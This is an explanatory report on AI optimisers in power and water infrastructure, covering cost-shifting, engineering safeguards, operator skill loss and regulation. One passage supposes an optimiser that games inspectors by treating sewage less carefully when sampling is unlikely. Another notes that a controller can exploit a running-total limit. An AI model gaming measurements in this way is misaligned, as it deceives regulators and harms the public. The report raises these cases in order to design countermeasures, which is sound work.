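Near misses happen more often than failures, so they provide evidence sooner. If a grid runs closer to its limits every year, its operator can see this in the logs and act before a blackout. In Virginia, data centres with about 1,500 MW of demand disconnected from the grid in 2024, two years before a loss of about 3,800 MW. But near misses can't reveal a danger that comes without warning, such as two programs interacting badly for the first time.

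### One year's account

Suppose an electricity company installs AI to set its reserves, schedule maintenance and manage its crews. It saves £12 million in a year after paying for the software, and it pays no compensation for outages. Researchers compare this with a staged roll-out and a replay of past storms, and estimate four costs to others:

- The smaller reserve leaves an extra 40–160 MWh of demand unserved each year.
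- Postponed repairs would have cost £5 million now, and customers will pay £5–9 million for them in ten years.
- With fewer standby crews, recovery from storms is slower. Averaged over many years, this adds 50–250 MWh of unserved energy a year.
- Changes in power station output add somewhere between −2,000 and +4,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year, so emissions may have fallen.

Converting these into money requires a value of lost load. Ofgem has chosen £24,040 per MWh for its incentive scheme from 2028, based on the cost of real interruptions. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* gives a similar headline figure of £23,271, close to the £23,575 (in 2025 prices) from a 2011 study. The account also uses £200 per tonne of CO₂ and a discount rate of 3.5% a year, the rate NESO used for savings to society. The central estimates are the midpoints of the ranges.

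| Operator's saving | £ million | Cost shifted to others | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller reserve | 4.0 | More power cuts | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Postponed repairs | 5.0 | Repairs in ten years | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fewer standby crews | 2.0 | Slower recovery | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Less energy, minus the cost of software | 1.0 | CO₂ | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 12.0 | Total | 5.3 | 11.2 | 17.0 |

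On the central estimates, society gains £0.8 million. The full range runs from a gain of £6.7 million to a loss of £5.0 million, so the researchers can't be sure that the software is worthwhile. The four costs are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, although a bad storm could increase both kinds of power cut. To avoid counting a loss twice, the researchers would put power cuts caused by worn equipment in the first row and only the repair bill in the second.

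Two rows depend on the value of lost load. On the central estimates, society breaks even if that value is about £27,400 per MWh, only 14% above Ofgem's figure. The value should probably be higher for long outages after storms than for ordinary ones. If each MWh lost in slow recoveries cost 50% more, the central gain of £0.8 million would become a loss of about £1 million.

The present value of the postponed repairs depends on the discount rate. At 3.5%, a £7 million bill in ten years counts as £5.0 million today. At 1% it counts as £6.3 million, and at 7% as £3.6 million. The next table shows the central estimate of society's gain or loss, in millions of pounds, for different combinations.

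| Value of lost load per MWh | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 3.5% | Discount rate 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | +3.0 | +4.3 | +5.7 |
| £24,040 | −0.5 | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| £40,000 | −4.5 | −3.2 | −1.8 |

The operator saves £12 million in every case. It may also prefer a high discount rate because its investors expect a high return. That rate can be right for deciding how the company spends its own money, but customers will pay for these repairs in ten years, and some of them aren't customers yet. The choice of rate matters even more for damage further in the future. A £1 million repair in 25 years counts as £423,000 at 3.5% but £184,000 at 7%.

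## What limits can be built into the optimiser?

Engineers can give an optimiser rules that it can't trade off against other goals, leave room in its plans for forecast errors, and put a separate check between the software and the equipment. These measures protect only what someone has thought to list and can measure. Most tests so far have used simulated grids and water systems, and several of the methods predate modern AI.

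### Penalties and hard constraints

A penalty counts against any plan that crosses a limit, but the optimiser will still choose such a plan if the saving outweighs the penalty. A hard constraint makes the optimiser reject every plan that crosses the limit, however much the plan would save.

In the town with the water tank, the two-metre rule had a shadow price of £20 per metre per day. If engineers replaced the rule with a penalty of £30 per metre per day, the software would normally keep the tank at two metres, because going lower would cost £30 to save £20. But if electricity prices tripled one day, the saving might rise to £60, and the software would let the tank fall below two metres. Patel and colleagues' pump software also treated tank limits as penalties.

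Using only hard constraints also has a drawback, because the program produces no plan if a pump failure makes it impossible to keep every tank above its minimum. Engineers often let the software break some limits in such an emergency, at a very high penalty. The sizes of these penalties determine which customers lose water first.

### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* requires a plan to stay within a limit with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a power line can carry 100 MW, and the actual flow differs from the scheduled flow by a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 MW. A normal variable lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time. To keep the flow within the rating 95% of the time, the operator therefore needs

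scheduled flow + 1.645 × 5 ≤ 100,

so it can schedule at most 91.8 MW. A 99% limit replaces 1.645 with 2.326 and allows 88.4 MW. Giving up another 3.4 MW cuts the expected time above the rating from 438 hours a year to 88.

These percentages apply to one line. If 100 such lines all run at their 99% limits and their errors are independent, at least one will exceed its rating in 63% of hours. To keep all 100 within their ratings 95% of the time, the operator could schedule only 83.6 MW on each.

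The calculation also depends on the standard deviation. If it doubles to 10 MW in a storm, a line scheduled at 91.8 MW exceeds its rating in 21% of hours instead of 5%. A chance constraint also treats an overload of 1 MW the same as one of 50 MW, whereas a limit on conditional value at risk takes the size of the overload into account.

### Robust optimisation

In *robust optimisation*, engineers define a range of conditions, and the software finds the cheapest plan that stays within its limits in all of them. Engineers don't need to estimate how likely each condition is.

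Suppose ten wind farms feed the 100 MW line, and each may produce up to 4 MW more than forecast. If they all did so at once, the flow would be 40 MW above schedule, so a fully protected plan can schedule only 60 MW on the line. This is a lot of capacity to give up for something that may almost never happen.

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim let the planner choose how many forecasts can be as wrong as possible at the same time. They call this number Γ (gamma). Here the most the operator can schedule is

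100 − 4Γ,

which is 84 MW when Γ is 4. The price of robustness is what the operator gives up for the protection. If each megawatt-hour on the line earns £20, that price is £320 an hour with Γ = 4 and £800 with full protection. (Their method also keeps a linear problem linear, so standard software can still solve it.)

The right Γ depends on whether the farms' forecast errors are correlated. Suppose each farm's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −4 and +4 MW. The 84 MW schedule then overloads the line in about 1.3% of hours if the errors are independent, but in 30% of hours if a shared weather forecast makes all ten errors identical.

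Robustness can also be cheap, as it was in Newman and colleagues' model forest.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the software a score to maximise and a separate measure of harm to keep below a threshold. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a set of simulated grid-control tasks designed with grid operators, explain the usual approach. For a single limit, the software maximises

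expected reward − λ × (expected harm − permitted harm).

The training program typically raises λ when the harm exceeds the permitted amount and lowers it when the harm is below that amount. The penalty therefore changes during training, unlike the fixed £30 in the water-tank example.

A threshold of one overload a day on average still allows 30 overloads on one stormy day if the other 29 days of the month have none. Marchesini and colleagues note that power grids mostly need limits that hold at every moment, but limits on a total over time are easier to fit into existing learning methods. The software may also cross the threshold while it is learning, which is a good reason to train it in a simulator.

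### Safety filters

A *safety filter* checks each action that the software proposes and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. Suppose two pumps share a water main that can safely carry 100 litres a second. The software proposes 70 litres a second from the first pump and 50 from the second, which is 20 too many. If x and y are the two flows, the filter

minimises (x − 70)² + (y − 50)², subject to x + y ≤ 100.

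It cuts each pump by 10, to 60 and 40, which gives a squared distance of 100 + 100 = 200. Taking all 20 from one pump would give 400.

The nearest safe action may cost more or do more harm than another safe action. If the second pump uses more electricity, the operator would save more by cutting only that one. If customers are using 120 litres a second, the tank that supplies them now loses 72,000 litres an hour. The filter will keep draining the tank to protect the main unless engineers add the tank's level to the filter's limits.

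Finding the nearest safe action can take too long when the software controls hundreds of devices. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural network to approximate the calculation, but the method's mathematical guarantee then holds only to within the network's learning errors. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) uses exact corrections early in training and phases them out as a grid controller learns to propose safe actions. This saves computing time in emergencies that last milliseconds, but without the correction step, nothing would catch an unsafe action in a situation the controller hadn't learned to handle.

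In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter that simulated the consequences of each action prevented every violation on two simulated tasks unrelated to infrastructure. Software using this filter scored at least as well as software trained by a standard constrained-learning method. A filter that used a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations, but far fewer than occurred with the standard method.

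### A filter on a simulated grid

The results for power grids are less clear. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested how well different controllers kept a small simulated grid running after a line was disconnected. Before each action, the filter simulated one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, it blocked the action and did nothing instead. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

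| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, no filter | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

With the filter, the ordinary controller lasted three times as long, but lines still reached 114% of their limits, probably because blocking a bad action doesn't remove an overload that the lost line has already caused. Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead can also miss an overload that builds up over several steps.

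On a larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps, including the one without a filter. Line loading was slightly higher with only the filter (91%) than with no protection (88%). The paper appears to be an unfinished draft, since it still contains an instruction to insert the figures. It is best read as an illustration of how filters work and fail.

### Using a trusted controller as the yardstick

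Many waterworks already have a simple pump controller that has kept tanks at safe levels for years. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, use it to limit a machine-learned controller. They give each controller risk points for letting the water level stray from its target and for using a lot of pumping power. At every step, the learned controller's total must satisfy

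total risk ≤ (1 + λ) × the trusted controller's total risk.

With λ = 0.1, the learned controller can accumulate at most 10% more risk than the trusted one would have. Raising λ leaves more room to cut costs and carbon emissions. The software enforces the limit by allowing only actions that keep the learned controller within it. Yang and colleagues prove that a weighted average of the two controllers' actions can't guarantee this limit unless the learned controller has zero weight. They also report lower energy costs and emissions in an experiment on a building's water supply.

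The limit applies to a running total, though, so a controller that has done well so far can later do badly for a while without exceeding it. Suppose the trusted controller would have collected 1,000 points by now, the learned one has collected 800, and the limit is 1,100. The rule alone would let the learned controller add 300 points in a single hour.

### Can engineers prove that a neural network is safe?

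Neural networks can solve optimal power flow very quickly, but their answers may break the grid's limits. One remedy is to repair each answer. *AI for Power Systems* (2025), Van Hentenryck's slides for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes two repairs. One scales the generators' output until supply matches demand, and the other shifts output between generators until there is enough reserve. For a problem that included possible equipment failures, his method cut computing time from over 2.5 hours to under 10 milliseconds. The slides give no violation rates, and neither repair removes an overload on a line.

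Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, instead try to prove how bad a network's worst answer can be:

1. They choose a range of conditions, in this case demand at each place between 60% and 100% of its normal maximum.
2. A program works through the network layer by layer, calculating the highest and lowest values that each output could take anywhere in that range.
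3. If these bounds are too wide to settle the question, the program divides the problem into smaller cases and checks each one.

Training also penalises a quickly computed version of these bounds, so the network learns to avoid bad worst cases as well as typical errors. The table shows the results on the largest test grid, which has 793 connection points. Power is in units of usually 100 MW, and voltage is a multiple of the normal voltage.

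| | Ordinary training | Training on worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Largest breach of a generator's power limit in 5,000 tests | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Proved upper bound on that breach | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Proved upper bound on a voltage breach | 53 | 0.35 |
| Cost optimality (100% is best) | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Training time | 20 hours | 28 hours |

The two networks would look equally safe in ordinary testing. The first network's bound of 3,820 is nearly 30 times the whole grid's demand, so it mainly shows that the program couldn't narrow down the worst case. The second network's worst breach is between 0.76 and 4.66.

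Worst-case training didn't reduce cost optimality here, but it fell from 97.8% to 95.8% on a 300-point grid. On the smallest grid, with 57 points, the proof ruled out line overloads. But a voltage breach of 0.35 is large, since grids usually keep voltage within about 10% of normal. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the breach may need to be smaller before operators can use such networks widely. An operator can cap a generator's output at its limit, but has no equivalent way to cap voltages and line flows.

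### Fewer actions and independent checks

Engineers can also limit which actions the AI can take. RAND did this in its simulated grid, where restricting AI to small changes prevented the worst outcomes. A single substation in *RL2Grid* can have over 65,000 possible configurations. Marchesini and colleagues ranked actions by how long each kept the grid running, then let the software choose from the highest-ranked ones. On the smallest grid, the easier task allows 50 actions and the harder one 209. But they ranked the actions under normal conditions, so an easy task might exclude the action that would help most after a rare failure.

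The simulator behind *RL2Grid* also limits how often software may switch the same line, which protects the equipment from wear.

Independent physics checks are slower but can catch errors that the AI can't detect in its own answers. Giraud and colleagues compared two neural networks with a conventional optimiser on the 793-point grid. One predicted voltages everywhere and was about 60,000 times faster than the optimiser. The other predicted only the generators' settings, and a standard solver then calculated the flows. It was only 140 times faster, but whenever the solver finds a solution, supply and demand balance everywhere on the grid. A 140-fold speed-up may be enough for decisions operators make every five minutes.

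Some checks don't need a computer model. A float switch in the town's tank could start a pump whenever the water fell below two metres, regardless of the software's commands. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites international guidance on putting such non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls.

### Bounded autonomy and manual fallback

*Bounded autonomy* means that software acts alone only within limits people have set, and hands control back to them outside those limits. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements for critical infrastructure.

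| What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|
| Nothing routine, because the software acts alone within fixed safety limits | Stabilising a grid within milliseconds |
| Watch the software and take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Approve important actions before they happen | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Set the goals, safety limits and conditions for handing over control | Crises and disaster recovery |

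This proposal rests on reasoning rather than a test. It broadly matches the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can oversee high-risk systems, including AI safety components in electricity, water and road traffic. Where relevant, these systems must also have built-in limits that the software can't override.

Human supervision is of little use if operators have no time to act. The Iberian blackout took about 90 seconds, so a grid needs an automatic fallback for events that fast, such as protective relays or a simple older controller. Doing nothing is a poor fallback if a line is already overloaded.

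Water systems usually leave people more time to respond, but an optimiser can reduce it. Halving a tank's minimum level, as in the earlier example, also halves the time staff have to notice a fault, reach the pumps and run them by hand.

### Can people still take over after years of automation?

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest work. The machine handles routine operation, so staff get less practice, but they must take over when something unusual goes wrong.

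Evidence from other fields partly supports her. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and handle the aircraft, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. A grid operator who takes over mostly has to do this kind of thinking.

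*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between patients may explain some of the fall.

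The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows how badly a handover from autopilot to crew can go. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic. The crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

There seems to be little comparable evidence from grid or water control rooms. It is probably safest to assume that staff will keep basic skills but take longer to work out what is happening. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend simulator training and exercises. An operator could also run the system by hand on a few scheduled days a year and record how long each handover takes. If staff need three hours to take over the pumps, a minimum tank level that guarantees only two hours of water is too low.

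### What about costs that nobody listed?

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they protect only what the engineers have modelled, measured and listed.

A correct proof may not apply if the model it relies on does not match the real grid. Giraud and colleagues proved their bounds for a grid with a fixed layout and demand no higher than its normal maximum. If a cold snap raised demand to 105% of that maximum, or a storm disconnected a line, the proof would no longer apply.

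If the town's level sensor sticks at three metres while the tank empties, the optimiser, the safety filter and any other check that uses that reading will all approve the plan. DLR's *Artificial intelligence for the safe and secure control of critical power grids* concludes that operators must guarantee the quality of input and output data at all times. No operator can fully guarantee that, so a float switch with no connection to the sensor is valuable.

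The list of limits is the hardest part to check, because a missing item doesn't cause an error message. Yang and colleagues include water levels and pumping power in their example of a risk score, but not water age or pressure surges. Their learned controller could therefore satisfy its guarantee while wearing out the pipes. Something similar may have happened in Giraud and colleagues' tests. Their worst-case training covered generators, voltages and lines, but not whether each place received the power it needed. On the largest grid, the match between supply and demand at individual places fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. (On the 300-point grid it rose slightly.)

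Operators can find some missing limits before they hand over control by letting the software produce plans for a few months without carrying them out, and comparing those plans with what the staff did. If the average tank level would fall by a metre, or pump starts would rise from one a day to twelve, the operator can ask who relied on the old pattern and add a limit if necessary. But this comparison covers only what the operator records. A hydropower company that doesn't count stranded fish won't see them in its data, so people who use the river need a chance to say what is missing.

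## What makes operators pay for the costs they shift?

Operators pay for the costs they shift when a regulator or court puts those costs in their accounts. Engineers can build limits into an optimiser, but an operator that gains from thinner margins has little reason to ask for those limits. In the reserve example, the operator had no financial reason to hold the extra 76 MW that society wanted.

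Governments have four main ways to change this.

| Instrument | What the regulator must know | How an operator can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Price | What customers would lose in a failure | Ignore dangers that it thinks too rare to matter |
| Performance penalty | How good the service was | Misreport results, or neglect whatever nobody measures |
| Minimum standard | How much protection is enough | Comply only on paper, or run exactly at the limit |
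| Liability with insurance | Little in advance, but a court must find the cause afterwards | Blame someone else, or go bankrupt |

Nearly all the evidence on how well different measures make operators pay for the costs they shift comes from cases without AI. Most of the new AI-specific rules are about disclosure.

### How Texas put a price on reserves

In 2014 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, began to set electricity prices with almost the same rule as in the reserve example, multiplying the cost of an outage by the chance of a shortage. Its *operating reserve demand curve* raises the price as reserves fall. In simplified form, it adds

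(value of lost load − energy price) × chance that reserves run short.

Suppose electricity costs $50 per MWh and the value of lost load is $5,000. The formula adds about $5 if the chance of a shortage is 0.1%, $99 at 2% and $990 at 20%. Once reserves fall to a set minimum, the formula treats a shortage as certain and the price reaches $5,000. Power stations that are running collect the high price, and a company that has sold more power than it can deliver must buy the difference.

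In the reserve example, the operator stopped at 233 MW, where the chance of a shortage was 1%. Under a curve using the full $10,000 value of lost load, suppliers would earn about $100 for another megawatt at that point. Providing it costs only $10, so they would keep adding reserve until they reached 309 MW, the best amount for society.

The regulator needs good estimates of the value of lost load and of how likely large errors are, but it doesn't need to know what software anyone uses. If it assumes that errors follow a bell curve and large errors are more common than that, the price will be too low just when reserve matters most.

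Expensive shortages give companies a reason to forecast well. Utility Dive reports that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, plans to use a Google weather model partly because a one-degree error can change its power needs by about 100 MW. Its finance chief said a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power, or roughly $1,000 per MWh.

### What happened when Texas froze

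The Texas electricity price first reached its cap, which was $9,000 per MWh at the time, during a heatwave in August 2019. ERCOT did not have to order power cuts. The high price may have helped avoid them, although many power stations would probably have run at full output anyway.

The harder test came in February 2021, when Winter Storm Uri froze power stations and gas equipment. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. The price stayed at or near the cap for about four days, so a 100 MW power station that kept running could have earned around $86 million before fuel costs, which were also extremely high. If such a storm came once in 20 years, that would average over $4 million a year.

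On paper, many owners had good reason to protect their equipment against the cold. Federal investigators had recommended such protection after a similar cold spell in 2011. Some owners may have thought another bad freeze very unlikely, or expected to run out of gas however well they prepared. They could not learn from prices that either belief was wrong until the storm arrived.

Customers also paid for pricing mistakes. Texas regulators kept the price at the cap for about 32 hours after ERCOT stopped ordering power cuts. Potomac Economics, the independent market monitor, put the extra cost at $16 billion, though less money than this changed hands because of existing contracts.

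Texas then cut the cap to $5,000 and had the price start rising at a higher level of reserves. In December 2025 it replaced the single curve with separate ones for different types of reserve. It also stopped relying on price alone and made winter protection compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. ERCOT avoided ordering power cuts in the cold spells of December 2022 and January 2024, but both were less severe in Texas than Uri, so they don't show how much the winter protection requirement helped.

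### How price caps can reward delay

Under a *price cap*, a regulator fixes for several years what a network company may charge and lets it keep some or all of what it saves. This rewards real efficiency, but it can also reward deferred maintenance.

Suppose a British water company has a five-year allowance that includes £10 million to replace old pumps. The company postpones the work, keeps half the saving and returns £5 million to customers. At the next review it asks for the £10 million again. If the regulator agrees, customers pay £15 million in total for one set of pumps and rely on worn equipment in the meantime.

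If AI inspection shows that the pumps are sound, postponing their replacement may be a real saving that the company deserves a share of. To tell whether it is, the regulator has to look at the condition of the equipment.

A regulator can tie a company's revenue to the condition of its assets, as Ofgem does with its Network Asset Risk Metric. The regulator and company agree at the start how far the company will reduce the risk from its ageing assets. The company keeps a share of the saving if it achieves this for less money, but has to return the money for any promised work it doesn't do.

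A regulator can also set standards for service quality. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka's *Incentive regulation, service quality, and standards in U.S. electricity distribution* (2010) compared 78 large utilities between 1993 and 1999. Where regulators rewarded cost-cutting, power cuts lasted longer, though they weren't clearly more frequent. Quality standards offset the harm. This makes sense, because a company that cuts its repair crews will take longer to restore power even if no more lines fail.

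States didn't choose their regulation at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The result also predates modern AI. It is still some of the best evidence that a cost incentive needs a quality requirement alongside it.

### How Southern Water avoided penalties

Performance penalties depend on accurate measurements. In 2019 Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, announced a £126 million package of fines and customer rebates for Southern Water's failures, which included misreporting its sewage treatment results. Staff had manipulated the sampling, in some cases by arranging for a treatment works to have no outflow when someone came to take a sample. This allowed the company to avoid penalties.

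An optimiser could produce a similar effect without falsifying anything. If inspectors usually sampled in the morning and its objective penalised each failed sample, the cheapest plan might be to treat sewage less carefully at night. Random sampling times or continuous sensors that the operator doesn't control would make this harder.

Penalties also work badly for rare disasters, because a company can collect rewards for good service for years while the danger grows. Minimum standards can let a regulator act before anything fails. The American track inspection waiver, for example, lapses when the track defect rate passes a limit. But the regulator has to choose the right limit, and an optimiser is likely to let defects rise almost to that level.

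### Who caused the failure?

Under liability rules, operators who expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to work out for themselves how much margin is enough, so a regulator doesn't have to decide this in advance. But someone who suffers a loss usually has to prove which decision caused it, and this is harder when an operator, a software vendor and a trained model all contributed to that decision.

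In this invented example, a transformer fails and starts a fire that destroys a shop. The vendor's model had put the transformer's chance of failing that year at 4%, but the true chance was 8%. The operator's manager had also raised the repair threshold from 5% to 10% to save money.

| | Old threshold, 5% | New threshold, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate, 4% | No repair | No repair (what happened) |
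| True chance, 8% | Repair | No repair |

Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's mistake. The vendor can answer that a correct estimate of 8% would still have been below the manager's threshold. The manager can answer that the model's estimate of 4% wouldn't have triggered a repair even under the old threshold of 5%. Both are right, but the shop would probably have survived if neither had made a mistake.

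Courts have other tests for harm with more than one cause, but they would still need the evidence. It would be especially hard to prove that the true chance of failure was 8%, because a transformer with a 4% chance also fails sometimes. An expert would have to compare the model's estimates with the records of hundreds of similar transformers, which the shop's owner is unlikely to have.

The operator may not have the necessary records either. According to a complaint in Wilden's article, most utilities couldn't reconstruct an AI system's actions. A court would need at least the data the model used, its estimate, the software version, the threshold and who had changed it.

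RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that there may be no way to understand an AI system's reasoning after it makes a harmful decision. Complete records wouldn't explain that reasoning, but in the transformer example it is enough to know that the neural network produced 4%, how often such estimates were wrong, and what the operator did with them, even if nobody knows why the network produced that figure.

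### What courts and insurers have done

A government can spare victims most of this argument by making the operator pay regardless of fault and leaving the operator to recover money from the vendor. California does this for property damage when a utility's equipment starts a wildfire. The operator may not recover much, because software contracts often limit a vendor's liability to roughly what the customer paid for the product.

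Making an operator liable doesn't ensure that its owners pay, because a regulator may let it pass the costs on to customers. San Diego Gas & Electric wanted to charge customers $379 million of its costs from the 2007 wildfires. California's regulator refused in 2017 because it found that the company hadn't managed its equipment prudently. A disaster can also cost more than a company can readily pay, as PG&E's bankruptcy showed.

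It is much harder to claim compensation for ordinary power cuts. After the 1977 blackout in New York City, the state's highest court let a business claim against Con Edison for gross negligence. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) it rejected the claim of Julius Strauss, a tenant who fell on dark basement stairs while going to fetch water. Strauss had a contract with Con Edison for his apartment, but his landlord held the contract for the stairs. The court wanted to keep the utility's liability within manageable limits, so Strauss had to bear the loss.

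Texas courts have similarly protected operators from liability since Uri. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which shields it from most lawsuits, and an appeals court ruled that power generators owed retail customers no duty to supply electricity continuously. If those rulings apply to a future blackout, proving that an optimiser had cut the reserve too far would do little to help those customers recover their losses.

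No court appears to have divided the blame for an infrastructure failure between an operator and its AI vendor. A revised EU directive will make some claims over such failures easier to pursue, for products sold from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect exists. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, but not lost business.

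Insurance can turn a rare loss into a premium that the operator pays every year. It works best when the insurer checks the risk. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, inspected customers' boilers as well as paying for explosion damage. An insurer could do the same for an optimiser by asking for records of margins, thresholds and failed forecasts, and charging operators more if they didn't have them.

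So far, some insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers were asking US regulators to approve AI exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. These clauses may not affect a program that schedules pumps, since it doesn't generate text or images, but broader exclusions could.

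Insurers have good reason to worry about software that many operators share, because one faulty update could bring 30 claims on the same day. If insurers exclude this risk, operators will have to bear it themselves or, more likely, share it with their customers.

### What New York and Connecticut want to know

Regulators can't set a sensible price or standard for software they don't know about. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered twice-yearly reports covering gas, water and electricity, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026).

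Utility Dive reports that utilities must list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures for it. The commission will then compare these with accepted frameworks for managing AI. Its order names some current uses. For example, National Grid is using software from GridCARE, the company behind the 300 GW claim, to find room on the grid for large customers. But the commission says the full extent of AI use is still unclear.

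The first reports are due in mid-November and none appear to be public yet, so the order has not yet produced any information about shifted costs. WXXI News reports that the commission will use the results to consider what further rules it needs.

To find out whether an operator is cutting a margin, the commission would need to ask for its thresholds and margins, and for every change to them. A list of AI systems would be a good start, but a utility could truthfully report that it uses AI to plan maintenance, that a manager approves the plans and that it has a written policy, without mentioning that it had doubled its repair threshold.

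Connecticut may ask for more detail. In their October petition, its attorney general and consumer counsel ask for details of each AI system, how closely people oversee it and which outside vendors are involved, WSHU reports. The petition covers electricity, gas and water, and cites statements about AI by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource, according to Keller (2026). The regulator doesn't appear to have ruled on it.

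Arizona's inquiry is more about opportunity. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry into Potential Use* (2026) describes a case opened in March to explore how AI could deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably. A trade article, EE Power's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove*, proposes a useful rule for the case. AI could monitor and recommend freely, but any action that changes the state of the grid should trace back to a person's decision or a human-approved procedure, and the system should log every step.

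That rule would allow a system like Swissgrid's autopilot, which acts alone within an approved threshold. It would also help a court decide the transformer case, provided the log included changes to the threshold and the utility kept the log long enough.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways mostly come under separate EU safety law. The duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

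Companies that develop such systems must:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health and safety
- check the quality of the training data
- document how the system works and how accurate it is
- make it record events automatically
- design it so that people can oversee it and intervene
- protect it against errors, faults and cyberattacks.

An operator that uses the system must follow its instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs. If the AI causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must report it within two days of learning of it. Breaking the high-risk rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

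Many optimisers may fall outside these rules, because it isn't clear which count as safety components. In the version of the Act the EU adopted in 2024, the definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components in infrastructure as things that protect it but aren't needed for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A program that schedules pumps to save electricity could fit the first description but not the second, even though its schedule may determine how much water a town has in an emergency.

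A utility that buys early may also avoid the new duties for years, because systems already on the market when the rules take effect generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

The minimum period for keeping logs is six months, unless another law requires longer. That might be enough for a blackout, where investigators start work the next day, but it is far too short for maintenance, because extra wear can take years to cause a failure.

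### NERC and Ofgem

NERC doesn't appear to have a mandatory standard specifically for AI that controls the grid, but its existing standards apply to the company, whatever software it uses. A utility that violates the N-1 rule can't excuse itself by blaming the optimiser, and US law allows fines of more than $1 million a day for each violation.

An opinion article in Utility Dive argues that some utilities will need audit trails for AI anyway. NERC's standard CIP-015-1 requires utilities to monitor their control networks for intruders, with a deadline in October 2028. The article suggests that utilities using AI for this monitoring ask the vendor whether it could produce a full audit trail for any decision in the past three years. This advice is the writer's, not NERC's, and concerns security rather than safety margins.

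Ofgem relies on guidance for AI in the energy sector, which it published in May 2025 and updated in May 2026. The original version explained how to use AI within existing rules and didn't add legal duties. Ofgem also runs an "AI Reg Lab", where companies can test a real or hypothetical use of AI against the guidance with a panel of experts.

Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab February 2026* (2026) reports that engineers at a session on software that classifies equipment and predicts its condition wanted to see what the system had changed, why, and how reliable the change was likely to be. At a July session on using AI to decide what to invest in, participants concluded that companies shouldn't rely on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody can explain or challenge it, according to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026). Ofgem says these are participants' views and not its own position, but it is considering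 them as it reviews its approach.

### The case against new rules

New rules could keep operators using old practices that are worse than the software. CSIS cites a Federation of American Scientists report that identified 12 valuable uses of AI for the grid, of which even the most mature weren't in use at scale in the United States. Operators still rely on fixed line ratings and overworked inspectors.

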